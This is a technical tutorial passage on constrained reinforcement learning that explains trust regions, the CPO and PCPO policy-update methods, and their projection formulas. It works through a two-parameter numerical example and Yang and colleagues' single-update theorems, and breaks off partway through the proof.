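# Improving a policy within a trust region, then projecting it onto a safe set: methods and guarantees in reinforcement learning

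## Cost limits, trust regions and projections

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent often has to meet other requirements too. For example, a robot arm in a factory should assemble the product quickly without damaging itself or hurting the people working next to it. Constrained reinforcement learning handles such requirements by adding a second quantity, called the cost, whose expected total must stay below a fixed limit.

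One family of methods splits each round of learning into two steps. The first changes the agent's behaviour to raise expected reward, within a small region where the method's estimates are reliable. The second moves the result to the nearest behaviour estimated to respect the cost limit. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known of these methods, PCPO, though the underlying ideas are older. SPACE followed in 2021. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) then introduced CUP, which does not use the linear and quadratic approximations of its predecessors.

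### A robot with a cost limit

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, devised a task called Circle. A robot moves on a flat plane and at every step earns the reward

$$R = \frac{v \cdot (-y,\, x)}{1 + |r - d|},$$

where $(x, y)$ is its position, $v$ its velocity, $r$ its distance from the centre and $d$ the radius of a target circle. The numerator is large when the robot runs fast and anticlockwise far from the centre, and the denominator is smallest on the circle itself. The robot also pays a cost of 1 for every step it spends outside a strip around the line $x = 0$. For the simplest robot, a point mass, the circle has radius 15 and the strip reaches only 2.5 to either side. There are no walls, so nothing but the cost keeps the robot inside. At unit speed the full circle pays 15 per step, while a loop small enough to fit within the strip pays about 0.19.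 Whoever trains this robot on reward alone gets a robot that leaves the strip.

A policy $\pi$ is the robot's rule of behaviour: for each state $s$ (position, velocity and so on) it fixes the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action $a$. In the work treated here the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its parameters $\theta$. Two numbers describe how good and how costly a policy is:

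$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C_t\Big].$$

Here $R_t$ and $C_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 (0.995 in Circle) that makes later steps count slightly less. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is the problem of finding the policy with the highest $J_R$ among those with $J_C(\pi) \le h$, where $h$ is the cost limit. The violation $b = J_C(\pi_k) - h$ of the current policy $\pi_k$ is positive when $J_C(\pi_k)$ is above the limit and negative when it is below.

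The limit applies to the expected total cost, so a policy can satisfy it even if some runs far exceed it. Achiam and colleagues set $h = 5$ for the point mass, in runs of 50 to 65 steps. A policy might stay inside the strip in nine runs out of ten and spend 50 steps outside it in the tenth. The tenth run has a discounted cost of about 44, so the average is about 4.4 and the policy satisfies the CMDP's limit. If one such run would wreck the machine, an expected-cost limit is unsuitable, or at least the cost function needs more thought.

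The phrase "safe policy improvement" also refers to a different group of methods, which accept a new policy only when the data show, with high probability, that it is no worse than an old one. These methods define safety relative to the old policy's return, whereas a CMDP defines it as keeping a separate cost within a limit.

### Predicting what a new policy will do

Linear programming finds the best policy for a small CMDP with known transition probabilities. A neural network controlling a robot is far too large for that, so the usual approach is to improve the current policy in small steps, using runs recorded under it. Each step requires estimating how much reward and cost a new policy would produce before anyone has run it.

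The answer starts from the advantage. Write $V_R^{\pi_k}(s)$ for the total reward to expect from state $s$ under the current policy, and $Q_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ for the total if the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference, $A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a) = Q_R^{\pi_k}(s,a) - V_R^{\pi_k}(s)$, so it measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The cost advantage $A_C^{\pi_k}$ has the same definition with costs in place of rewards. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used advantages to write the difference between two policies exactly:

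$$J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d^{\pi}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi$ visits, with later visits discounted. An advantage is the expected value of the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. To prove the identity, we sum these terms, with discounting, along a run of the new policy. The values of all states after the first cancel, which leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the starting state. The same identity holds for cost.

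If a new policy has a non-negative expected advantage in every state, $J_R$ cannot fall, whatever states the policy visits. But Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) observe in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* that, with estimated advantages and a network of limited size, the new policy will almost always have a negative expected advantage in some states. Whether the gains outweigh the losses then depends on how often the new policy visits each state. The recorded runs come from the old policy, so measuring these frequencies would mean running every candidate, including the unsafe ones.

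The way around this is to keep the old states and change only the actions. Let $\bar{A}_R(\pi)$ be the average of the advantage $A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ when the states come from $d^{\pi_k}$ and the new policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. This gives

$$L_R(\pi) = J_R(\pi_k) + \frac{\bar{A}_R(\pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

We can estimate this quantity, called the surrogate, from recorded data by counting an action double if the new policy would choose it twice as often as the old one. At $\pi = \pi_k$ the surrogate agrees with $J_R$ in value and gradient, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the real return. Replacing rewards with costs gives a cost surrogate $L_C$ with the same property.

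What counts as small enough? Schulman and colleagues have a helpful way of seeing where the error comes from. Let the two policies act side by side with the same random numbers, and suppose that they pick different actions with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The surrogate accounts correctly for the first disagreement. It misses what happens later, when the new policy has already wandered into states that the old one would not have reached. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the chance of at least one disagreement within 50 steps is already about 39%. Achiam and colleagues turned the argument into a bound:

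$$\big|J_R(\pi) - L_R(\pi)\big| \le \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi, \pi_k)[s]\big].$$

$D_{TV}$ is half the summed absolute difference between the two policies' action probabilities in a state, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage in any state. Both shrink as the policies approach each other, so the error shrinks faster than the step between them, but the bound is useless when the policies are far apart.

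### The trust region and the TRPO step

A method that uses the surrogate therefore has to stay near the current policy, and it needs a measure of nearness. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single state is

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k)[s] = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}.$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they give every action the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$, averaged over the states that $\pi_k$ visits, is at most a step size $\delta$.

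Robot policies typically draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean is computed by a neural network. For two such distributions with equal variance, *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) gives the divergence as half the squared difference between their means, divided by the variance. The limit used in the Circle experiments, $\delta = 0.01$, therefore allows the mean of a single motor command to shift by about 14% of its standard deviation in a typical state.

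Network parameters are a poor guide to this distance, because a change of 0.1 in one weight may alter the robot's behaviour completely and the same change in another may do almost nothing. The Fisher matrix $H$ supplies the exchange rate. At the current policy the KL divergence is zero and so is its gradient, which leaves a quadratic function as the simplest useful approximation:

$$\bar{D}_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)^T H\, (\theta - \theta_k).$$

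In parameter space the trust region is then an ellipsoid, narrow along directions to which behaviour is sensitive and long along the others.

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), the method of Schulman and colleagues, looks for the highest reward surrogate inside this region. Let the reward gradient $g$ be the direction in which that surrogate rises fastest. The step solves

$$\max_\theta\; g^T(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)^T H (\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta,$$

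and the solution is

$$\theta = \theta_k + \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^T H^{-1} g}}\; H^{-1} g.$$

The update adjusts the reward gradient to favour parameters that can change a lot without changing behaviour much, then moves in that direction to the edge of the trust region. Inverting $H$ directly is impractical for a large network, so TRPO approximates $H^{-1}g$ by the conjugate gradient method, which only needs products of $H$ with vectors. Schulman and colleagues found ten iterations sufficient. A line search then shortens the step until the surrogate, computed without the linear approximation, improves and the actual KL divergence is within the limit. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

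TRPO's theoretical guarantee does not cover the algorithm used in practice. Schulman and colleagues prove that, with exact advantages, return never falls under a scheme that subtracts a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence in any state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty's weight is almost 40,000 times the largest advantage, so the scheme permits only tiny steps. The practical algorithm replaces the penalty with a cap on the average divergence and works with estimates. The evidence for it is experimental. With the cap set at $\delta = 0.01$, it learned simulated hopping and walking, while an older method with a fixed step coefficient failed to move its robots forward.

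Papers also differ in the direction of the divergence. TRPO measures it from the old policy to the new, while Achiam and colleagues measure it from the new policy to the old. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the choice makes no difference to the improvement bound. For small steps, both directions also lead to the same matrix $H$.

### Projection onto a half-space

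TRPO does not constrain cost. If a policy has only two parameters, each policy is a point in a plane, and the trust region is an ellipse around the current policy. The true constraint set is the set of policies in this plane that keep $J_C$ below $h$. Its boundary may curve in any way, and tracing it would require running a great many policies.

The recorded runs do provide the violation $b$ at the dot and the cost gradient $a$, an arrow in the direction in which the cost surrogate rises fastest. Draw a straight line at right angles to the arrow, at the place where cost would reach $h$ if it kept rising at the present rate. The line divides the sheet, and the side away from the arrow's head is the linearised constraint set:

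$$a^T(\theta - \theta_k) + b \le 0.$$

With thousands of parameters the line becomes a flat surface and the permitted side a half-space. (The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the surrogate matters here. Leaving it out of $g$ would not change the TRPO step at all, but leaving it out of $a$ puts the line in the wrong place, since $b$ is an amount of cost.)

Now place a second dot on the forbidden side. Projecting it means moving it to the nearest permitted point, and with an ordinary ruler that is the foot of the perpendicular. If the line is horizontal at height 1 and everything below it is permitted, a dot at (4, 3) goes to (4, 1). It keeps all its sideways movement and loses only the part that crossed the line. A dot that already lies on the permitted side stays put. For any point $\theta'$ the rule is

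$$\theta' \;\longrightarrow\; \theta' - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{a^T(\theta' - \theta_k) + b}{a^T a}\right) a.$$

If we measure distance with $H$ instead of the Euclidean norm, the nearest point in the safe set is generally different, and the path to it is generally not perpendicular to the set's boundary.

For a given violation, the projection moves the policy further where cost changes less steeply. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) shows that if the current policy breaks the cost limit, the shortest way back has length $b / \lVert a \rVert$, where $b$ is the violation and $a$ is the cost gradient. With a violation of 2, the policy moves by 0.2 if the gradient has length 10, and by 4 if it has length 0.5. Where cost is nearly flat, the projection can therefore move the policy well outside the region where the linear approximation is close to the true boundary.

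### Multiplier methods and CPO

Before anyone projected policies in this way, the common approach was to fold cost into reward. A multiplier method maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \beta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - h)\big).$$

The weight rises while the policy's cost is over the limit, at a speed set by the learning rate $\beta$, and falls when the cost is under it. The weight is adjusted because a good fixed value is hard to guess. When Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on Circle with a weight of 1, it incurred enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

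An adjustable weight lags because it reacts to violations that have already happened, so only the policy at the end of training can be expected to respect the limit. In the same task, the multiplier method behaved well until around the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and cost rose faster than the weight could adjust. For the point mass, setting the initial weight to 1,000 kept cost within the limit but substantially reduced reward. In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues still describe this lag as the main weakness of such methods, which correct too little while the weight is small, become too cautious once it has grown, and oscillate between the two.

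Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed as the alternative, puts the trust region and the cost limit into one problem:

$$\max_\theta\; g^T(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^T(\theta - \theta_k) + b \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)^T H (\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta.$$

The solution moves the policy parameters along $H^{-1}(g - \nu a)$, where $\nu$ again weighs cost against reward. But CPO recomputes $\nu$ at every update from the current gradients and constraint violation, so the weight doesn't lag behind the policy. It then runs a line search, as TRPO does.

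On the sheet of paper, CPO picks the best point in the overlap of ellipse and half-space. If the whole ellipse is on the permitted side, the limit plays no part and the result is the TRPO step. If the whole ellipse is on the forbidden side, the problem has no solution. That happens when $b > 0$ and

$$\frac{b^2}{a^T H^{-1} a} > 2\delta,$$

that is, when the policy breaks the limit by more than one step can repair. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues write that CPO's problem becomes infeasible when the current policy violates the limit, which is too strong, since after a slight violation the two regions still overlap.

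When they do not, CPO takes a recovery step, which only lowers cost:

$$\theta = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{a^T H^{-1} a}}\; H^{-1} a.$$

In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, almost exactly so for the point mass, while the multiplier method overshot and undershot it. Both methods used the same trust region, which makes the comparison fairer than many. In most tasks, however, the researchers also added a safety margin by including in the cost the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state, and they measured success mainly on this stricter cost. Without the margin, CPO still came near the limit on the real cost, though less reliably.

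The recovery step does not use the reward gradient $g$. Each such step lowers the estimated cost by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, a^T H^{-1} a}$, so a badly unsafe policy may need many of them in a row, and a step size $\delta$ a hundred times smaller means about ten times as many. During these steps, the robot gets better at running in circles only by chance. Because of this slow recovery, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues separated improving the reward from meeting the cost limit, so that every update, even one that starts from an unsafe policy, begins with a step for reward.

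## The two-step update, worked through

PCPO follows the pattern of projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest permitted point. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the gradient step with a TRPO step and allowed "nearest" to be measured by either the policy's behaviour or its network parameters.

### From two problems to one formula

The reward step solves the same problem as TRPO. It maximizes the reward surrogate within the trust region, without regard to cost, to produce the intermediate policy $\pi_{k+\frac12}$.

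The projection then picks the closest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_\pi\; D(\pi, \pi_{k+\frac12}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_C(\pi) \le h.$$

We can compute the cost surrogate $L_C(\pi)$ using only the runs recorded under $\pi_k$. The robot therefore never acts on the intermediate policy.

Yang and colleagues state the cost condition without the surrogate's factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, although one of their proofs includes it. At $\gamma = 0.995$, a program without the factor would put the boundary of the linearised constraint set 200 times too far from the current policy. A safe policy could then far exceed the real limit before the projection took effect, and the projection would move an unsafe policy 200 times too far.

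PCPO approximates both problems as TRPO and CPO do, with linear surrogates and a quadratic KL divergence. The reward step then has TRPO's closed-form solution, and the projection becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \tfrac12 (\theta - \theta_{k+\frac12})^T L\, (\theta - \theta_{k+\frac12}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^T(\theta - \theta_k) + b \le 0,$$

where the matrix $L$ determines how to measure distance. Setting $L = H$ gives the KL projection, and setting $L$ to the identity matrix $I$ gives the L2 projection. Strictly, a KL distance from the intermediate policy calls for a Fisher matrix computed at that policy. Yang and colleagues reuse the one from the reward step to save time, on the grounds that the step is small.

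The solution takes two lines. Attach a multiplier $\mu \ge 0$ to the cost condition and set the derivative to zero, which gives $\theta = \theta_{k+\frac12} - \mu L^{-1}a$. If the intermediate policy already satisfies the condition, $\mu$ is zero and nothing moves. Otherwise the new policy lies exactly on the boundary, and inserting $\theta$ into $a^T(\theta - \theta_k) + b = 0$ fixes $\mu$. Together with the TRPO step this gives the whole update:

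$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta H^{-1} g - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\eta\, a^T H^{-1} g + b}{a^T L^{-1} a}\right) L^{-1} a, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^T H^{-1} g}}.$$

The term $\eta H^{-1}g$ is the TRPO step. In the numerator, $\eta\, a^T H^{-1} g$ is the predicted change in cost from this reward step, and $b$ is the violation before the step. Their sum is the predicted amount by which the intermediate policy exceeds the limit. The correction moves the policy against the vector $L^{-1}a$, and the denominator $a^T L^{-1} a$ is the fall in predicted cost per unit of that movement. The maximum with zero makes the correction zero when no excess is predicted.

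In pseudocode, with the two steps written separately, the algorithm is:

```
start with parameters θ
repeat:
    run the policy and record states, actions, rewards and costs
    estimate g, a, b and H from the record
    θ' ← θ + η H⁻¹g                          (reward step)
    excess ← aᵀ(θ' − θ) + b
    if excess > 0:
        θ' ← θ' − (excess / aᵀL⁻¹a) L⁻¹a     (projection)
    θ ← θ'
    discard the record
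```

The record must be discarded because the surrogates describe only policies near the one that produced it. Unlike a multiplier method, PCPO has no weight on cost to tune. It also has no line search, which Yang and colleagues count as an advantage over CPO. Without one, however, PCPO doesn't check the linear and quadratic approximations against the actual surrogates and KL divergence before the robot acts on the new policy.

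### An example with two parameters

The numbers in this example come from no paper. They describe an imaginary policy with two parameters, and the reader can check them by hand:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \delta = 0.5, \quad g = (1.2,\, 0.8), \quad a = (1,\, 1), \quad b = -0.5.$$

The current policy is half a unit below its cost limit. It is at the origin, so every pair of coordinates is a change from it. The entry 4 in $H$ means that a change in the first parameter produces four times the KL divergence of an equal change in the second. The value $\delta = 0.5$ is fifty times the one used in the Circle experiments, chosen only to give round numbers. With a smaller $\delta$, and $b$ reduced in proportion to $\sqrt{\delta}$, the geometry is the same at a smaller scale.

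For the reward step, $H^{-1}g = (0.3,\, 0.8)$ and $g^T H^{-1} g = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, so $\eta = 1$ and the intermediate policy is at $(0.3,\, 0.8)$. This step raises the reward surrogate by 1 and the predicted cost by $0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1$. The slack was only 0.5, so the intermediate policy is 0.6 over the limit.

The KL projection removes this excess by subtracting a multiple of $H^{-1}a = (0.25,\, 1)$. Subtracting the vector once lowers the cost by $a^T H^{-1} a = 1.25$, so the required multiple is 0.48. This subtracts $(0.12,\, 0.48)$ and puts the new policy at $(0.18,\, 0.32)$. The L2 projection subtracts a multiple of $a$ instead. Subtracting $a$ once lowers the cost by $a^T a = 2$, so the projection subtracts $(0.3,\, 0.3)$ and puts the new policy at $(0,\, 0.5)$.

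The L2 correction is shorter than the KL correction, with a Euclidean length of 0.42 against 0.49, but it changes behaviour more, with a quadratic KL of 0.225 against 0.144. The KL projection gets most of its cost reduction from the second parameter, which it can change with little effect on behaviour. The L2 projection changes both parameters equally because Euclidean distance does not account for how much each one affects behaviour.

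This also makes the L2 result depend on how the network is parameterized. Suppose we store twice the first parameter and halve it wherever the network uses it. The robot behaves as before, but $H$ becomes the identity matrix, so the L2 projection gives the same policy as the KL projection. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the policy that the KL projection gives.

CPO solves jointly for the best point that lies in both the trust region and the constraint set. Along the boundary of the constraint set, where the two coordinates sum to 0.5, the gain in reward surrogate is $0.4 + 0.4\,x_1$, with $x_1$ the change in the first parameter. The gain grows with $x_1$, so the best point is at the edge of the trust region, at $(0.5,\, 0)$.

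| Update, starting from $b = -0.5$ | New policy | Change in reward surrogate | Predicted cost minus limit | Quadratic KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward step alone | (0.3, 0.8) | +1.000 | +0.6 | 0.500 |
| PCPO, KL projection | (0.18, 0.32) | +0.472 | 0 | 0.116 |
| PCPO, L2 projection | (0, 0.5) | +0.400 | 0 | 0.125 |
| CPO, joint solution | (0.5, 0) | +0.600 | 0 | 0.500 |

CPO's advantage here follows from how the two updates are defined. CPO maximises $g^T(\theta - \theta_k)$ over all points that lie in both the trust region and the linearised constraint set. If the current policy respects the limit, PCPO's KL-projected policy is always one of these points, so it cannot achieve a higher value. The projection puts it in the constraint set, and projecting onto a half-space never increases the distance to a point already inside it. The current policy is inside, so the new policy is at least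 as close to the current policy as the intermediate policy was, and therefore within the trust region.

The L2 projection does not guarantee this, because it shortens Euclidean distances but can lengthen distances measured by $H$. If the example is changed to $g = (0,\, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the reward step goes to $(0,\, 1)$ and the L2 projection moves it to $(-0.5,\, 0.5)$. The quadratic KL there is 0.625, which exceeds $\delta$. The gain of 0.5 is larger than CPO's 0.447 only because the L2 update violates the trust-region constraint, which CPO satisfies.

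The KL-projected policy and CPO's solution are more closely related than the table suggests. Whenever the cost limit affects the update and the joint problem has a solution, both lie on a single line. It starts from the point on the boundary that is nearest to the current policy in KL terms, here $(0.1,\, 0.4)$, and follows the boundary in the direction

$$u = H^{-1}\!\left(g - \frac{g^T H^{-1} a}{a^T H^{-1} a}\, a\right),$$

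which is the part of the reward step that leaves predicted cost unchanged. In the example $u = (0.08,\, -0.08)$. PCPO goes $\eta$ times $u$ along this line, which is once, while CPO continues to the edge of the trust region, five times as far. The L2 projection goes the wrong way along the boundary, to $(0,\, 0.5)$, and so gains less reward than the starting point $(0.1,\, 0.4)$ would have given.

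The projection removes most of the reward step in this example because the reward and cost gradients point in almost the same direction. If they were at right angles under the inner product defined by $H^{-1}$, the projection would leave the reward step unchanged. CPO's lead over PCPO is also measured only on the approximate problem. The linear estimates are exact at the current policy, and CPO moves further from it, using its whole KL allowance while PCPO uses less than a quarter.

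### Starting from an unsafe policy

If the current policy instead exceeds its limit by 2 and everything else stays the same, CPO's problem has no solution. Predicted cost can fall by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, a^T H^{-1} a} = \sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.118$ inside the trust region, so no point there satisfies the limit. CPO therefore takes its recovery step, which leads to about $(-0.22,\, -0.89)$ and leaves the policy 0.88 over the limit. *ACPO* (2023), a constrained method for average reward per step rather than discounted totals, derives the same kind of step by minimising the linearised cost $b + a^T(\theta - \theta_k)$ within the trust region. It then adds the reward gradient to its recovery rule, so it takes reward into account even during recovery.

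PCPO takes the same reward step as before, to $(0.3,\, 0.8)$. The predicted excess there is 3.1, and the KL projection removes it by subtracting $2.48 \times (0.25,\, 1) = (0.62,\, 2.48)$. This puts the new policy at $(-0.32,\, -1.68)$, on the linearised limit.

| Update, starting from $b = 2$ | New policy | Change in reward surrogate | Predicted cost minus limit | Quadratic KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
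| CPO, recovery step | (−0.22, −0.89) | −0.984 | +0.88 | 0.500 |
| PCPO, KL projection | (−0.32, −1.68) | −1.728 | 0 | 1.616 |
| PCPO, L2 projection | (−1.25, −0.75) | −2.100 | 0 | 3.406 |

PCPO corrects the whole violation in one update by leaving the trust region. Its quadratic KL of 1.616 is more than three times $\delta$, and with the L2 projection the KL is almost seven times $\delta$. For a robot with a single motor command of fixed variance, the limit of 0.5 would let the mean command shift by one standard deviation, while 1.616 corresponds to a shift of 1.8. The linear estimate of cost may be well off that far from the current policy, so meeting the linearised limit does not guarantee that the real cost is below $h$.

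The update also lowers the reward surrogate by 1.728, even though it began with a step for reward. Moving straight to the nearest point on the boundary would have lowered it by 1.76. The reward step raised the surrogate by 1 before the projection, but it made the final decrease only 0.032 smaller.

The size of the excursion has a simple formula. Under the KL projection, the repair and the movement along the boundary are at right angles in the geometry of $H$, so their KL contributions add:

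$$\text{quadratic KL} = \underbrace{\tfrac12\, \eta^2\, u^T H u}_{\text{movement for reward}} + \underbrace{\frac{b^2}{2\, a^T H^{-1} a}}_{\text{repair}}.$$

In the example these are 0.016 and 1.6. The first part never exceeds $\delta$, which agrees with the upper bound of $\delta + b^2/(2a^T H^{-1} a)$ that Yang and colleagues derive for updates from unsafe policies. The repair part does not contain $\delta$. Yang and colleagues defend the linear approximation of the constraint set on the grounds that it is accurate when $\delta$ is small, which is reasonable for a policy that respects its limit. But when a policy badly violates its limit, the size of the violation determines how far the projection moves it, and no choice of $\delta$ can shorten that move.

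PCPO corrects a large violation in fewer updates than CPO, but with a larger KL step. If the gradients stay the same from one update to the next, CPO can lower predicted cost by 1.118 per update, so from $b = 2$ it reaches the limit in its second update. For a violation $n$ times as large as one CPO recovery step can remove, CPO needs about $n$ updates, while PCPO needs one update with roughly $n^2$ times the permitted KL. At $b = 20$, CPO would need 18 updates and PCPO would need one with a KL of 160. A linear estimate should not be expected to hold over such a distance.

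CPO's cautious updates also have a drawback, because each additional one requires new runs of a policy that is still unsafe. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, one update took 50,000 recorded steps for the point mass and 100,000 for the four-legged robot. If cost is close to linear between the current policy and the limit, PCPO avoids most of those unsafe runs. Whether it is close to linear depends on the task and cannot be determined from the formula.

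### When CPO has no solution

CPO needs its recovery step only when the trust region and the constraint set do not intersect, which for a positive $b$ means $b^2 > 2\delta\, a^T H^{-1} a$. Yang and colleagues give this condition in the caption of their diagram, but their text wrongly treats any violation as enough. In the example the threshold is $b = 1.118$, and below it CPO can repair the violation within its ordinary update. When $b = 0.5$, CPO's joint solution is $(0.3,\, -0.8)$, which lies on the linearised limit and at the edge of the trust region, and the reward surrogate falls by 0.28. PCPO with the KL projection goes to $(-0.02,\, -0.48)$, also on the limit, and the reward surrogate falls by 0.408. CPO therefore recovers from this mildly unsafe policy as fast as PCPO and gives up less reward. Achiam and colleagues noted in 2017 that the joint problem sometimes remains solvable after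 a bad step, in which case CPO recovers without any special rule.

With the KL projection, PCPO's update leaves the trust region once $b$ exceeds $\eta\,|a^T H^{-1} g|$, which is 1.1 in the example. This value never exceeds CPO's threshold, so there may be a narrow range of violations, here between 1.1 and 1.118, in which CPO still has a solution but PCPO's update already leaves the trust region.

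The threshold also depends on the step size, since it grows with $\sqrt{\delta}$. If $\delta$ were 0.005 in the example, CPO would need its recovery step whenever $b$ was at least 0.11. How often CPO needs the recovery step in an experiment therefore depends partly on the settings the researchers chose.

### Computing the update for a large network

The formula contains $H^{-1}g$ and, for the KL projection, $H^{-1}a$. Achiam and colleagues' network for the four-legged robot has about 4,500 parameters, so its $H$ has about 20 million entries. PCPO therefore computes each vector with the conjugate gradient method, as TRPO does. To find $H^{-1}a$, the method starts from $x = 0$ and updates $x$ repeatedly until $Hx$ is close to $a$.

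With two parameters, two iterations give the exact answer. After one iteration, the method has only reached a multiple of $a$. In the example, this is $(0.4,\, 0.4)$, while the exact vector is $(0.25,\, 1)$. If PCPO used $(0.4,\, 0.4)$ for the correction, its "KL projection" would end at $(0,\, 0.5)$, the same point as the L2 projection.

Stopping conjugate gradient early causes the most error when $H$ is ill-conditioned, meaning that its largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. The ratio is 4 in the example and can be far larger in a real network. Yang and colleagues tested PCPO in a simulated road grid where the agent controls traffic lights. With ten conjugate gradient iterations, PCPO with the KL projection violated the cost limit more than TRPO, which optimizes reward without regard to cost. They traced this to an inaccurate $H^{-1}a$, and with twenty iterations both the error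 and the violations fell. The L2 projection avoids this error because its correction uses $a$ directly, and it needs only one conjugate gradient computation instead of two.

A more recent method, *KFCPO* (2025), removes the iterations by approximating the Fisher matrix separately for each layer of the network, in a form that can be inverted directly. It also blends the reward and cost gradients according to how close the agent is to its safety limit.

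Current implementations of PCPO may also differ slightly from the published algorithm. OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning methods, computes the closed-form update with the KL projection and sets $b$ to the logged cost per episode minus the limit. According to its guide to PCPO, it then runs the line search written for CPO on the result, with up to 200 attempts, although Yang and colleagues present the lack of a line search as one of PCPO's merits.

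The difference is largest for unsafe policies, because a line search shortens the whole update, including the part that repairs the violation. In the example with $b = 2$, a search that enforces the trust region, as CPO's is meant to, would have to cut PCPO's update to 56% of its length. The policy would then still be 0.89 over the limit, almost the same as the 0.88 that CPO's recovery step leaves. With this search, PCPO loses its fast recovery, so tests of PCPO with the search are weak evidence about PCPO without it, and vice versa.

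### Several limits

A robot may have to limit more than one cost, such as one for leaving the strip and another for overheating its motors. CPO handles this by solving a small auxiliary problem with one variable for each limit and one for the trust region. For PCPO, Yang and colleagues propose alternating projections, which project the policy onto the first cost's constraint set, then project the result onto the second's, and so on.

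Projecting onto each limit once may not be enough, because a later projection can undo an earlier one. In the example with $b = -0.5$, a second limit might require the first parameter to rise by at least 0.1. The L2 projection onto the original limit ends at $(0,\, 0.5)$. Projecting that onto the second limit gives $(0.1,\, 0.5)$, which again exceeds the original limit, by 0.1. Another round of both projections reduces the excess to 0.05, the next to 0.025, and the policy approaches $(0.1,\, 0.4)$, where both limits hold. The KL projection avoids this problem here because its result, $(0.18,\, 0.32)$, already satisfies both limits.

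Repeated rounds lead to a policy that meets all the linearised limits, if one exists. That policy may not be the nearest one to the intermediate policy, so with several limits the result can depend on the order in which the program handles them.

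## What is proved about a single update

In the worked example, we evaluated each update with the same linear and quadratic estimates that produced it. The robot's real reward and cost can differ from those estimates. Yang and colleagues prove two theorems that bound how bad the real reward and cost can be after a single update with the KL projection. Theorem 3.1 applies when the current policy meets its cost limit, and Theorem 3.2 applies when it does not.

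### Theorems 3.1 and 3.2

When $J_C(\pi_k) \le h$, Theorem 3.1 gives

$$J_R(\pi_{k+1}) - J_R(\pi_k) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_R}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le h + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_R$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected reward advantage. This is the $\epsilon$ in the surrogate's error bound, and $\epsilon_C$ is the same quantity for cost.

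When the current policy breaks the limit by $b > 0$, Theorem 3.2 gives the same two inequalities with $\delta$ replaced by

$$\delta + \frac{b^2}{2\,a^T H^{-1} a}.$$

The added term is the KL divergence spent on repairing the violation, so both bounds loosen as the violation grows.

The reward inequality, which Yang and colleagues describe as a lower bound on improvement, has a negative right side. It therefore limits how much one update can reduce reward but does not guarantee any gain. An algorithm could satisfy it while making the policy slightly worse at every update.

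For safe policies, the theorem is also no reason to prefer PCPO to CPO, because Achiam and colleagues had already proved the same two bounds for CPO. Those bounds apply only when CPO's joint problem has a solution, so Yang and colleagues' contribution is Theorem 3.2.

### The proof

The proof shows that the new policy stays near the old one, and then that nearby policies have similar reward and cost. For the second part Yang and colleagues use Achiam and colleagues' bound on the surrogate's error, which gives

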